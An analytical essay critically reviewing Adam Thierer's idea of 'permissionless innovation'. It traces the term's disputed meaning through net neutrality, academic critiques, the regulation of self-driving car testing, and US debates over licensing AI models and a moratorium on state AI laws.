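Even people who liked the phrase "permissionless innovation" disagreed about who should be free from whose control. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television without paying the broadcasters. Aereo's chief executive asked whether the country was moving toward a "permission-based system" for technology.

A day later, in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, Geoffrey Manne (2014), a law and economics scholar who admires Thierer's book, complained that people were abusing a good idea. He argued that the idea concerns permission from the government. Nobody objects to needing a landlord's permission to rent an office, and he thought that using somebody else's television programs or broadband network was no different. Contracts also bring in the revenue that pays for those programs and networks.

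One of Manne's examples of the abuse of the phrase "permissionless innovation" was a 2009 statement by Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and later worked for Google. Cerf had praised the freedom to launch a service without first negotiating with internet providers. Manne then learned that Cerf had coined the phrase with obstacles created by private companies in mind. In an update, Manne conceded that his own version was the "bastardized" one, and cheerfully declared the original wrong.

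Thierer says he could never find out who first used the phrase "permissionless innovation." Vint Cerf later applied it to permission from governments as well, and credited light regulation for the internet's growth. Writing for the Internet Society in 2014, Leslie Daigle started from the question of whose permission you need to set up a new online service, which covers both meanings.

The difference matters most for net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat all lawful traffic alike. Suppose a start-up launches a video service and a broadband company wants to charge it for faster delivery. In Cerf's view, the government should forbid the charge because the start-up should not need the broadband company's permission. Manne's view is that the government should not forbid it in advance without evidence of harm. Thierer's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it protects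 experiments with new business models, and charging for faster delivery is one.

Thierer sides with Manne. In Reason's *Uncle Sam Wants Your Fitbit*, he criticizes Lawrence Lessig, Tim Wu and other scholars for treating private code, rather than public law, as the main threat to online freedom. But Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC, defended his net neutrality rules in 2015 by saying that innovators could introduce products "without asking anyone's permission." The FCC adopted those rules that February, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

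Manne conceded that needing permission from a true monopolist might be a problem, and much of the dispute depends on that concession. His landlord comparison works when a tenant can go to another landlord. A start-up has no such alternative when it wants to reach a household with only one fast broadband provider, and neither does an app developer whom Apple turns away from the iPhone's App Store.

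### "Innovation without representation"

The fullest academic critique is Taylor Dotson's *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (2015). Dotson works in science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technology. He uses "governing mentality" to mean a set of half-examined assumptions that limits what people think politics can do. He argues that people who absorb Thierer's assumptions stop asking whether to steer a technology and ask only how to adapt to it, which suits innovators, technology companies and their wealthier customers.

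Dotson argues that taxi and hotel rules represent people whom a new business might hurt, and that a company that disregards the rules gives those people "innovation without representation." He cites hotel taxes that pay for safety inspections and a taxi cooperative in Alexandria whose roughly 225 drivers help run the business and earn a better living than they would with Uber or Lyft.

He is right that such people often have no other way to influence a product they don't buy. But regulation doesn't represent everyone either. Passengers who can't find a cab and drivers who can't get a license have little say at the taxi commission.

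Dotson also accuses Thierer of attacking a straw man. Some versions of the precautionary principle mean only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing harm. Thierer borrows the phrase "trial without error" from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky to mock excessive caution, but according to Dotson, Wildavsky wanted trials small enough for people to learn from mistakes, along with reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harm.

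Thierer partly conceded this point, without naming Dotson, in Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017). He granted that the precautionary principle takes many forms and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest, and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. The second admission is a large concession because his rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims serious harm, and that burden is hard to meet without an agreed definition of harm.

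His answer was "soft law," meaning industry codes, negotiated best practices and other informal guidance. He observed that the Obama administration already relied on it for drones, driverless cars and facial recognition. He acknowledged that people on both sides worry about whether anyone can enforce it.

Dotson's colleagues criticized his diagnosis less than his remedy, which was for scholars to use social psychology to write simple stories that would compete with the libertarian ones. Raman (2015), in *The Practices of Making Innovation Public*, asked how he knew that the public sees technology as liberating, when European officials worry about protests against it. Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, warned against explaining everything by culture. Dotson (2015), in *Challenging Convergences in Lay Thought and STS Practice*, replied that he had meant the stories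 as one tool among several, and suggested that activists wait to use them until someone had tested them.

### Public money and public rules

In a footnote, Dotson doubts that permissionless innovation has ever existed. He writes that even the internet came out of government-funded research and infrastructure and depends on countless regulations and standards.

The point about funding is true but weakens Thierer's argument only a little. A government can pay for a network and then let anyone use it without a license, which is roughly what happened in the 1990s. The point about rules weakens his argument more. In the R Street Institute's *Bucking the 'mother, may I?' mentality*, an op-ed promoting the 2014 edition, Thierer wrote that Apple "didn't need a permit to produce the first iPhone." But Apple needed the FCC's approval before it could sell the phone. Steve Jobs said at the January 2007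 launch that he was announcing it early because the approval would take a few months.

A defender could fairly reply that the FCC checked the phone's radio emissions, not whether it was a good idea. But one of the most successful products in history still went through an approval process before release, and because that process was narrow, it did little harm.

Some rules created the freedom that Thierer celebrates. AT&T long barred its customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephone network. It had written the ban into terms it filed with the FCC, so the government had also helped keep competitors out. In 1968 the FCC ended the ban, and later rules let people plug in modems, which is how most Americans first reached the internet. The FCC was restricting a private owner, much as Cerf later wanted it to restrict broadband companies.

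### Experiments on bystanders

Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, raises the issue of consent. He writes about self-driving cars rather than Thierer's book, but American states have governed those cars much as Thierer recommends. Stilgoe (2020) begins *Who's Driving Innovation?* with Elaine Herzberg, who "did not know that she was part of an experiment." In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her six seconds earlier, but its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking down.

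Uber had sent test cars to Arizona after a dispute with California, which required a $150 permit and crash reports. Uber refused to apply, and California revoked the cars' registrations in December 2016. Arizona's governor welcomed the cars and criticized California's regulations. This was innovation arbitrage between states. Federal investigators blamed the crash mainly on the inattentive employee, but also faulted Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

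After the crash, the governor quickly suspended Uber's tests, and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Stilgoe uses the phrase "tombstone mentality" for the habit of waiting for a death before regulating. Bornschlegl (2020) singles out the phrase in *Let us take over!*, a mostly favorable review.

Defenders of testing can reply that human drivers kill more than 6,000 American pedestrians a year, and nobody asks those pedestrians for consent either. If testing brings safer cars sooner, delay also kills people. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told critics to "do the bloody math." This answers a demand for individual consent, which no road user could satisfy. It is a weaker answer to a demand for public consent, in which a legislature decides what risks to allow and on what terms. Voters give public consent to ordinary cars through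 licensing and traffic law, and California's permit was a low-burden form of the same consent.

Stilgoe's more original objection concerns learning, which is central to Thierer's theory. Thierer defends trial and error because people learn from mistakes, and Stilgoe asks in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* who does the learning. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, steering itself in "Autopilot" mode, drove under a truck. Investigators learned from Tesla's data that the car had failed to detect the truck, but not why. Tesla claimed that its customers had driven more than a billion miles in Autopilot mode by the end of that year, while its official report to California on self-driving tests covered 550 miles in four cars.

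If a company keeps its test results private, only the company learns from a risk that the public bears. Thierer could fairly easily accept a rule requiring companies to share those results, since he prefers disclosure to restriction. In 2021 federal regulators ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, while still allowing them to test their cars.

Stilgoe (2017) goes further in *Seeing Like a Tesla*. He complains that American governments let their roads be used as a laboratory and watch from a distance, and he wants them to help design the experiment. Bornschlegl finds this plan vague and doubts, as Thierer would, that governments can be relied on to put the public first.

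### Artificial intelligence

The 2016 edition mentions AI only in passing. The following year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo and Russell applied the book's default of permitting innovation to AI, recommending patience while the technology was young. An essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog describes AI policy as a choice between a red light and a green light, though it acknowledges that many approaches lie in between.

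Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, openly called for a permission requirement in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Thierer, who had moved from Mercatus to the R Street Institute, opposed the idea. In 2024 he proposed instead that Congress create a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. He argued that states were about to produce conflicting laws that only large companies could afford to follow.

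He took the term from commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from most regulation of passenger safety on private spacecraft, and it has extended the ban several times. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because space passengers must sign a statement that they understand the risks, and the agency still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. Like Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in 2018, people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan have usually not agreed to the risk.

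In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Thierer testified in favor of the moratorium on May 21, and the House passed the bill the next morning by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium is the best evidence that his ideas have influenced legislation, although large technology companies also wanted relief from state rules.

The moratorium went beyond the book in two ways. Thierer had wanted technology laws to expire within two years, and the moratorium would have lasted ten. He had also wanted governments to respond after harm appeared, but the House text would have blocked most state laws aimed specifically at AI, including those that responded to harm. It exempted criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like anything else. Senator Marsha Blackburn worried about the moratorium's effect on a Tennessee law that lets musicians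 sue over AI imitations of their voices. Such lawsuits are close to the kind of remedy Thierer recommends.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that the proposed ten-year moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Thierer answers that AI is a national market and Congress should write the rules for it. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for a decade with neither state nor federal rules. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

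President Trump revived the effort in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a bill overriding many of them. As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a general moratorium, and states continue to write their own laws. California's law, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a license to release a model. Thierer objects to a disclosure law like this mainly because a state wrote it.
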